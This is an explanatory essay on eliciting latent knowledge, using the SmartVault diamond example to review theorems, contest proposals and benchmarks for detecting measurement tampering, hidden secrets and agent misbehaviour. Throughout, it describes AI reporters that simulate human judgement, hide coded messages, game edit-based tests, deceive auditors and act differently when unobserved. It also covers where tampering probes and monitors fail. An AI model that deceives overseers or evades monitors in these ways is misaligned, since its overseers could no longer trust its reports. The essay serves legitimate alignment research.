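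Assuming that the AI and its developers share one set of variables strengthens the negative result in one respect, since feedback can't guarantee honesty even when everyone means the same thing by "diamond". The assumption also limits what the theorems can show about the observation standard, which was supposed to determine the value of $Y$ when there is no narrator to stipulate it. In the theorems, $Y$ has a value because whoever drew the diagram put it there, just as the narrator of the story about the photograph stipulated where the diamond was.

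Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, and that the evaluator reasons with a correct model of the world, which they admit is too optimistic. Theorem 5.1 relies on an earlier result that holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one score, under two conditions. The best answer must vary with the circumstances, and the answer must not influence anything else that affects the score. The second condition holds when people grade the reporter on recorded nights, but it fails when the reporter's answers decide which plan the SmartVault carries out, because a "yes" may then help cause the theft the reporter is asked about.

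Theorem 5.2 gives no probabilities. By definition, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either, so a method that produced an honest reporter 99 times in 100 would be consistent with the theorem. Experiments are needed to measure how often real training produces each kind of reporter. The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the reporter or have some other basis for choosing between reporters that score perfectly.

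Christiano and colleagues had already looked for a reason training would favor a translator over a human simulator. They considered preferring simple reporters, because a translator only has to define a few human concepts while a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But the human model has a fixed size, so translation becomes more complicated than simulation if the predictor's model is large and strange enough. Preferring fast reporters is more promising, since the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. This works only if the training nights pose problems hard enough to make simulating a person slow, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone can construct such a dataset.

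They also considered penalizing reporters that rely on the last things the predictor computes. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, whereas the simulator usually has to wait for the finished footage. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if he can do so unseen. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will steal it is still undecided. A reporter pushed to answer early can say at that point that the diamond is safe.

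Christiano and colleagues worry less about mistaken labels than Theorem 5.1 might seem to justify. If training favored the honest reporter for some other reason, a small enough number of errors wouldn't outweigh it. They suggest penalizing an answer only when people find another one unambiguously better, using an AI critic to point out how the labelers might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the result. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only agents that get the best possible score. A training method designed to accept a slightly lower score for the sake of some other preference may produce an honest agent.

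### When a perfect simulator would be truthful

So far the evaluation simulator has counted as a failure. Suppose instead that the observation standard defines what the question means, so that "the diamond is there" means that ideal observers would conclude that it is. Let $I$ be their verdict. Then $Y$ and $I$ are the same variable, and a reporter that simulates the ideal observers perfectly is truthful by definition. It is also honest as Friedl and colleagues define the term, because the value it assigns the highest probability is the same for $Y$ and $I$. If the ideal observers also did the labeling, the evaluator would never be wrong, and neither theorem would apply.

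Nobody can build that reporter by training on human labels. The people who produce the labels have a limited number of microphones and hours, so a reporter that learns to predict their labels has learned $H(n)$ for some finite $n$. Even by the observation standard, $H(n)$ is wrong wherever further observation would have changed the verdict. Someone who adopts the standard as a definition therefore still has to explain how training gets from $H(n)$ to $I$, which is as hard as explaining how it gets from $H(n)$ to the truth about the diamond.

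The Alignment Research Center uses "human simulator" to mean the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train another, and so on. It allows that this simulator might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might answer every question correctly. But relying on either possibility would require a new argument for it.

Crispin Wright's account of colour uses a contrast from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. For the observation standard, the question is whether observers would conclude that P because P is true, or P is true because they would conclude it. The biconditional "P if and only if ideal observers would conclude that P" could be true either way.

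The answer to "Does the vault make a good first impression on visitors?" depends only on how visitors would respond. A direct translator therefore has to predict their response, as does a simulator of those visitors. The two can differ only if one of them models the wrong visitors or predicts their response badly.

The diamond's presence, by contrast, explains the gemmologists' answer. They answer "yes" because light from a stone reached their eyes and the stone passed their tests. The translator and the simulator can differ whenever something interferes with that process. If nothing could ever interfere, they would always agree, although the translator would get its answer from the stone and the simulator from the gemmologists' reaction to it. The tiny machines interfere with the process for every possible observer. In that vault, even a perfect simulator of the ideal observers gives a false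 answer, unless we accept a definition that counts a dismantled diamond as still there.

### Two questions with the same training data

In a related puzzle, a reader asked the Alignment Research Center's researchers whether an AI should answer the same question differently in two communities that mean different things by it. In one community, "Is there a diamond in the room?" is about the diamond, while in the other it is about whether the speaker believes there is a diamond. Neither community can stage a case in which the two answers differ, so both produce the same training data.

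The researchers replied that it should, and that something in the training besides the labels would therefore have to differ. People who can't stage a case can still describe how the diamond's location would relate to other facts if someone had hacked the camera, and the owner can check whether the reporter's answers are consistent with those relations. Other questions may also help, because if many of them would also mean something different in the second community, the simplest way of answering them may carry over to the question about the diamond.

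For the observation standard, the second question is whether a person with AI assistance would believe there is a diamond. If the two questions always had the same answer, it wouldn't matter which one the reporter had learned. The researchers mention this possibility but say they aren't optimistic about it.

The reader also questioned the idea that an AI understands a question if it can predict what people would say about hypothetical cases. A person who is told that someone has hacked the camera and the diamond is in a robber's pocket will say that it isn't in the room. An AI can predict that answer just by modeling a person who accepts what they are told, without connecting the words to anything in its own model of the vault. The objection seems right. An AI can learn from the way people talk that they distinguish a diamond from a belief that one is there, but a translator also needs to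 know which part of the predictor's state is about the diamond.

This suggests a more general argument that ELK has a solution only if some part of the predictor's computation corresponds to the diamond in a way that people would find natural. ELK allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien but assumes that it has information about the diamond. If no such part existed, the translator and the simulator would both be complicated functions of the predictor's state that fit the labels, and nothing would mark one of them as the translator. Someone could identify the translator only if they already had all the information the predictor has.

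Translation may fail even if both models track the same stone. One predictor might follow the stone from place to place, as people do, while another infers its location from insurance claims and auction catalogues. Both predictors could be accurate, but a method that looks for an object that stays put unless someone moves it might find nothing to translate in the second.

This argument is right that training needs some difference between the reporters, but that difference may not have to be a concept that people and the predictor share. The translator's answer depends on what produced the footage, while the simulator's depends on the footage. This could be true even if the predictor's concepts were very strange. Several entries to the contest were attempts to use that difference.

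### Rewarding answers that respond to the world

Unlike the direct translator, the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the predicted footage is the same, so the owner might reward reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's state.

The Alignment Research Center answers that a simulator can vary its answers at random by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the footage. Suppose the footage shows an undisturbed diamond on 1,000 nights, and thieves took it on 50 of them. A person who sees such footage thinks there is a 5% chance of a theft. The translator answers "no" on the 50 nights with thefts. The randomizing simulator also answers "no" on about 50 nights, but only two or three of those are likely to be nights with thefts. Both reporters' answers vary equally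 and depend on the predictor's state, so both earn the same reward.

Many contestants therefore proposed rewarding answers that are *useful*. For example, a second AI might try to reconstruct the predictor's state from the reporter's answers, and the reporter would earn a reward if the second AI succeeded. Random answers would be little help to a second AI with limited computing power. But the reporter could send it information in code by varying the wording of its answers. If the owner removes that variation, the reporter could use its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The owner can avoid irrelevant questions like that one, but wherever tampering is possible, the footage leaves much about the vault uncertain. The reporter could then use even its answer about whether anyone has tampered with the camera as part of the code.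 The center gave prizes to the better versions of this proposal because it isn't obvious that a reporter could always find such a code with little computation.

Another prize-winning proposal penalizes sudden jumps in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber covers the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond, and repeats the theft with the screen going up twice as fast each time. People notice the screen in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth it goes up entirely between two frames. The simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe" at the tenth attempt, although the theft has barely changed, while the translator's answer stays "stolen" throughout. The penalty works only if similar situations correspond to similar states of the predictor. If a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" could change its record of a theft into a record of no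 theft, and an honest reporter's answer would then jump as well.

Other contestants tried to recognize the simulator by testing whether a second model could use its internal activity to predict human behavior. This should be possible because the simulator has to reason as a person would. The center replies that training could produce a scrambled simulator that gives the same answers but whose internal activity is useless for anything else. If simulating a person is much easier than translating, even the scrambled version may be easier than translating.

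### Editing a theft into the predictor's state

Abram Demski proposed giving the owner something like the narrator's power to stipulate what has happened. Instead of waiting for a theft that fools people, the owner edits one into the predictor's state. The procedure, as the Alignment Research Center describes it, goes roughly like this:

1. Take an ordinary night and question the reporter about it.
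2. Choose a question and a different answer, such as "What if the diamond had not been in the vault?"
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what changed.
5. Ask the reporter further questions about the new state, and have a person judge whether the answers are plausible.

In the best case for the proposal, the edit removes the diamond and leaves the footage unchanged. The owner knows that the diamond is gone because they specified the edit. A simulator without information about the edit answers from the footage, which still shows the diamond, and so gives the wrong answer. When the owner asked a trusted person to stage thefts, the simulator could still answer correctly because people could understand those thefts. With the edit, the owner would know the answer even if nobody could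 understand the method of theft.

The third step is weak because it uses the reporter's own answer to find the edit. For a direct translator, the smallest change that produces a "no" probably removes the diamond. For a human simulator, it may just change the predicted footage to show an empty pedestal. The owner would then think they had stipulated a theft when they had only stipulated a different picture. The test could still catch a crude simulator, because the new footage might show a diamond vanishing with nobody near it, and the reporter's other answers would make an implausible story.

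The Alignment Research Center gives two counterexamples. First, the reporter's answer may depend on many scattered parts of the predictor's state, with no fixed part representing the diamond, so it is unclear what a small, clean edit would be. Second, a reporter could be built to pass the test. It monitors one fixed part of the predictor's state, which the center calls the "signal". If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person answering as if that were true.

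For this reporter, the smallest edit that produces a "no" writes the message into the signal. This edit is much smaller than one depicting a realistic theft, so the search in the third step selects it. The reporter's later answers all fit the theft, and the owner finds nothing wrong. On a real night nobody has written a message, so when a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, the reporter goes back to simulating a person and answers "yes".

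The owner could add random noise to the predictor's state after each edit to destroy any message, but the reporter could write the message in many places so that some copies survive. Limiting how many places an edit may change would leave less room for copies. This could work when the predictor represents the diamond in one small part of its state. But when a realistic theft would change thousands of places, any limit that allows that edit also leaves room for thousands of copies.

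## Testing reporters against measurements they were not trained on

The owner cannot catch the reporter that watches for a coded message by questioning it, because the owner has nothing to compare its answers with. An experimenter can build a vault whose contents they already know, train the reporter on a weaker source, such as readings that a thief can fake, and hold back the record of the contents to score its answers. This is a finite version of the observation standard in which the extra evidence $w$ is an existing record, so nobody has to work out what imaginary gemmologists would have found. Friedl and colleagues' theorems do not establish how often training produces a human simulator, but researchers can begin to measure this with a held-back record.

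### A vault written in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four tests of this kind. One of them turns the SmartVault into a short computer program. The vault is a list that starts with one item, an object of the type "Diamond". Two pieces of code act on the list, first a protector's and then a robber's, and the program ends by printing three measurements. In one of their examples, the robber takes the diamond and every measurement still indicates that it is there:

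| Measurement | Reading when the diamond is there | What produces that reading after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest shine of any item | 5 | The protector has replaced the shine function with one that always returns 5 |
| Greatest hardness of any item | 5 | The protector has added a rock as hard as a diamond |
| Printed contents of the vault | Includes "Diamond" | The protector has made the vault always print "Diamond" |

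This is a fake positive. In a real positive, all three measurements indicate a diamond and there is one. The ground truth is whether the list contains a Diamond object at the end.

The predictor is a small language model that reads the code and forecasts the measurements. Roger and colleagues hand-wrote 29 easy templates for the protector's and robber's actions, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 hard ones, which can. The trusted set has 5,000 programs that use only easy templates, so the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set has 20,000 programs that also use hard templates. Of these programs, 10% are fake positives, 40% are real positives, 35% have three negative measurements, and 15% have measurements that disagree.

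A detector then has to separate real positives from fake ones. It may learn from the code, the measurements and the set each program came from, but not from the truth about an untrusted program. An owner who checked the vault by hand before the AI took over, and could not check afterwards, would have the same information.

Roger and colleagues chose not to put labelled tampering in the trusted set, partly because the labels would have to come from one more measurement, such as a person's judgement. They want methods that still work when something can fool that measurement too.

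They also had to decide how to score programs in which the protector tampers with a measurement but nobody takes the diamond. All three measurements are correct in these programs, but at least one would have been positive even if the diamond were gone. A detector that looks for the diamond should pass such a program, while one that looks for tampering should flag it. Either kind of detector could remove the incentive to tamper, so they left these programs out of the scoring. The excluded programs make up half of the data they generated.

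Sorting out those programs requires a counterfactual, and even in a page-long program there is more than one way to choose R. One robber in their sample code adds a hard stone if the vault's printed contents don't mention a diamond. If we remove the diamond before he acts, he may plant the stone and make the hardness reading positive, but he has no reason to do so if we remove it afterwards.

### Finding the fakes without labels

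Roger and colleagues score each detector by AUROC, which here is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Their best method on most of the tests uses failed tampering. When the shine reading indicates a diamond and the printed contents don't, something has interfered with at least one of them. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the predictor's internal activity, to distinguish programs with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. They apply it to programs in which every measurement is positive, hoping that successful tampering looks similar inside the predictor. On the vault, this probe scores 0.93.

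Another probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives may look stranger than real ones. It scores 0.91. A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the predictor to predict whether all the measurements are positive, using data that excludes untrusted programs with all-positive measurements. The retrained model is meant to rely on its representation of the diamond, since that is what makes the measurements agree on trusted programs. The method borrows from the Alignment Research Center's idea of a normal reason. It scores 0.89, but a version without one of the steps scores 0.90, and Roger and colleagues conclude that their explanation probably doesn't account for the result.

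An owner would also have to choose a cut-off score without labels. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of the positive programs, one for the fakes and one for the real ones, and aimed for a cut-off that would let through 5% of the fakes. The better probe let through 3.8% and the other 3.5%. If an untrusted set had 2,000 fake positives, about 76 would get past the better probe, along with any real positives that passed the same cut-off.

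For a ceiling, they train a detector on the true answers. Their paper contradicts itself about how near the other methods come on the vault. The results section puts none of them close to the ceiling, while a summary table and the discussion have four of them nearly matching it. Their forum post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, takes the more cautious view that no method reliably comes close. The other three tests leave less room for disagreement:

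| Test | Measurements | Source of truth | Best result without true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | The list at the end of the program | 0.93; distance from the ceiling disputed |
| Stories about an AI that must make a profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | GPT-4's answer about the account | Better than simple methods, far from the ceiling |
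| Edited texts | Whether the text has each of three features | GPT-4's answer about the original text | Better than simple methods, not close to the ceiling |
| Computer functions | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | Reference solutions, many of them by GPT-4 | No better than simple methods |

Roger and colleagues consider the vault the least realistic of the four tests, and the functions are the closest to a problem that engineers already have. That ordering is discouraging, but in the last two tests failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, so the best method has little to learn from. Roger and colleagues can't tell whether the poor results come from the methods or the datasets. The predictors were also small even for 2023, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Their scores are useful for comparing methods but provide little evidence of how well the same methods would work on a current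 model.

A more serious gap for the SmartVault is that people wrote the tampering, so no AI was searching for plans that would get past the probe. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the methods against an agent that gains by evading them.

### A probe that may have learned what the auditor would find

In the profit stories, GPT-4 describes an AI's plan to make a set amount of money by a deadline. Some of the AIs plan to deceive the auditor instead, with a fake bank website and fake customers who answer the phone. Each story ends before anyone carries out the plan. GPT-4 then predicts what the auditor would find, and separately answers whether the account would "actually (in truth)" hold the money.

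So the better source in this test is the same model, GPT-4, answering a different question. Because no real bank account exists that could contradict its answer, "the AI met its target" effectively means that GPT-4 would say it did, so the observation standard is correct by construction. A detector with a perfect score would have matched GPT-4's judgement of every plan, including any that misled GPT-4.

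Roger and colleagues also tried a version in which the text states whether the auditor's checks will agree and whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. Their best method failed on this version. They suggest that the probe might learn to answer "would the overseer find evidence of tampering?" instead of "is there any tampering?". The answer to both questions is "yes" for the stories with conflicting measurements and "no" for the trusted ones, so nothing in the probe's training distinguishes them. The answers differ when the tampering succeeds, which is when the owner needs to know whether there was any. If this explanation is right, the probe became a simple kind of human simulator.

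Roger and colleagues avoided this failure in some versions by training a whole model to predict evidence of tampering without first training it to predict the measurements. Those versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on the same stories. They suspect that learning to predict the measurements had made the failing model attend to what the auditor would notice. This suggests that the predictor's earlier training can influence which reporter the owner gets, even when the labels are the same.

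They could have asked a large chatbot for the answer instead of using probes, and this would have worked for some of these datasets. But in the cases that matter most, they expect a prompted model to say what people would think, because its training text never pairs the question with an answer that took more than human understanding to reach.

### Alice, Bob and harder questions

In the tampering tests, the predictor forecasts misleading measurements. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) instead studies models that give wrong answers themselves. Mallen and colleagues trained 96 such models on 12 sets of questions. If "Alice" appears in the prompt, the model answers as accurately as it can. If "Bob" appears, it uses an unreliable rule of thumb, as a careless person might check a long sum by its first digit alone. The answers given under "Bob" are sometimes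 right, and the mistakes are consistent, so a reporter could learn to predict those mistakes.

The experimenters know the correct answers, so they can check whether the model's internal activity still encodes them when its output follows Bob. They train probes in contexts where the model answers truthfully and test them in contexts where it doesn't. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the two contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than any it was trained on.

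Suppose the model's own answers scored 0.98 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob. If the probe recovered 89% of the gap, it would score about 0.93 in Bob's contexts, and if it recovered 75%, it would score about 0.86. The 75% figure matters more to the owner, who can label only easy nights and wants answers about hard ones. The probe kept most, but not all, of its advantage on harder questions, and the experimenters knew the answers to those questions too.

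Researchers have also used the same models to test whether a detector can flag something as unusual without information about what is true. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, a progress report from an open research group, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for distinguishing Bob-like from Alice-like behavior, and close to 0.99 where the model had learned the quirk strongly. In later experiments by Johnston and colleagues, no detector worked for every model and task. Those experiments are the better guide to how far these results generalise.

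*MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models among three tests of a newer method, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. It describes the quirky-model test as one dataset of 1,200 factual questions, but Mallen and colleagues introduced 12 datasets, so its scores may not be comparable with theirs.

These results may not generalize to other AIs. A quirky model learns to make errors when a particular name appears in the prompt and to answer correctly in similar prompts without it. Its knowledge of the right answer may be easy to find because training recently rewarded it for giving that answer. An AI that never had to answer truthfully about a stolen diamond might store the information differently.

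### Reading a secret from a model's activity

In another group of experiments, researchers train a model to keep a secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). The word appears nowhere in the prompt or the training data, so the model must infer it from the hints it learns to give. The researchers recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

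*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extends this to a suite of models. Some have learned the user's gender from training but deny knowing it. Others follow an encoded instruction in their prompt but never reveal its content. The experimenters chose each secret, so they can check any guess against it.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained something close to the reporter of the 2021 report. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in ordinary English. It starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples whose answers people or programs can check, such as what instructions the model had received, whether a film review was positive, and which words came just before or after the words that produced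 the activity. They then asked the oracle about secrets in altered copies of the model, whose activity it had not seen in training.

On Taboo, the oracle names the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal activity. On the encoded instructions, it is right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matches or beats the best plain questioning method on two of the three kinds of secret. On the third, plain questioning works better, so the owner would do better to ignore the internal activity. The most effective plain questioning method was to have the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

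A reporter could answer many questions correctly by reconstructing the text the model had read and reasoning from it, much as the human simulator reasons from the predicted footage. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, and then showed the models only a person's name, from which the facts can't be inferred. An untrained copy used as an oracle answered about 5% of questions about these facts correctly. Trained oracles answered about 14% correctly for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An earlier, similar experiment had found no clear improvement over chance.

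So the oracles report some information that isn't in the text, which a pure simulator of a reader couldn't do. But the best of them is still wrong about two times in three. This may be partly because of how the facts are stored, since the altered models themselves answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Nobody trained the oracles to express uncertainty, and they often answer with little basis, so an owner who hears "the diamond is there" can't tell whether the oracle read the predictor's state or guessed.

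*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model, which can draw on the model's internal states when it answers. Karvonen and colleagues' figures, from December 2025, are the more current measure of how well a reporter of this kind works. The models they examined are well behind the leading systems of 2026, and each had one narrow secret added, whereas ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once.

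### Behavior that reviewers have to label afterwards

When nobody has planted the misbehavior, someone has to go through the records to provide the better source. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collects runs in which AI agents worked on tasks and some misbehaved without being told to. It includes 8,229 runs that METR believes are harmless but has not checked thoroughly. METR estimates that 6% of these runs, or roughly 490, are mislabeled.

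METR therefore reports its results for monitors, which are models that read a run and flag bad behavior, only on the runs that people have fully reviewed. The best monitors reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91. These scores measure agreement with the reviewers. If an agent did something bad that left no mark in its transcript, the monitor and the reviewers would both pass the run, and the score would count the monitor as correct.

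Reviewers and monitors may also depend on the same evidence. For 4,426 runs, the record includes the agent's written reasoning, which often shows what the agent was doing. To test monitors on less readable records, METR made altered versions in which the reasoning is shorter, vaguer or in several languages. These changes imitate hard-to-read reasoning from real models. The labels stay reliable in this test because people assigned them from the readable version. If an agent wrote that way from the start, reviewers would have only the hard-to-read version to label from.

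### No score without an answer

The tampering tests assume that the measurements are good enough as long as nobody interferes with them. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post on the same research, describes this as the main difference from a broader kind of experiment, in which a weak supervisor trains a stronger model and may simply misunderstand the situation. In one such experiment, researchers at OpenAI trained a large language model on labels from a smaller one, which stood in for people supervising a more capable AI, and scored the larger model against held-out answers. They found no technique that reliably improved the results.

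The post argues that detecting tampering is more promising, because tampering has a structure that a method can look for. It also concedes that it lacks a precise definition of tampering that would settle whether a given dataset has this structure. Defining "a working sensor" raises the same difficulty. The experimenters can do without a definition because they know where the diamond is and can call a measurement bad when it disagrees with the list.

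Commenters on the post disagreed about whether such a structure would last. One hoped that deceiving the people who write or read a report differs enough from other ways of getting a high rating that a fixed method could recognize it from the AI's internal activity. Another argued that if people train an AI against their examples of tampering, the best remaining plan will probably have most of the effects of tampering without matching any example, and the AI will have an incentive not to distinguish clearly between desired and undesired behavior. This commenter thought the problem was small wherever people can oversee the AI well, but expected people to sometimes want it to do things they can't oversee. The existing tests can't settle the disagreement because they use fixed examples.

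An experimenter could go further than Roger and colleagues and write a program that simulates a vault containing the tiny machines. The program would replace the diamond with an object that responds identically to every operation the gemmologists could perform. A reporter that answered "the diamond is gone" would be marked correct, even though no observer inside the vault could have found this out. But the experimenter can mark the answer correct only because they can read the program, which is another source of evidence and a better one than anything in the vault. If they couldn't read it, they would have no correct answer to compare with the reporter's.

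Every scored case is therefore one that some further observation settles. The owner can rank these cases by how much further someone had to look, and check whether the reporter gets worse as that increases, as the quirky-model probes did when their share of the gap fell from 89% to 75%. A slow decline would be a reason to trust the reporter somewhat beyond the last case anyone can check, but a weak one if the AI behaves differently once nobody can check, because none of the scored cases would include that behavior.
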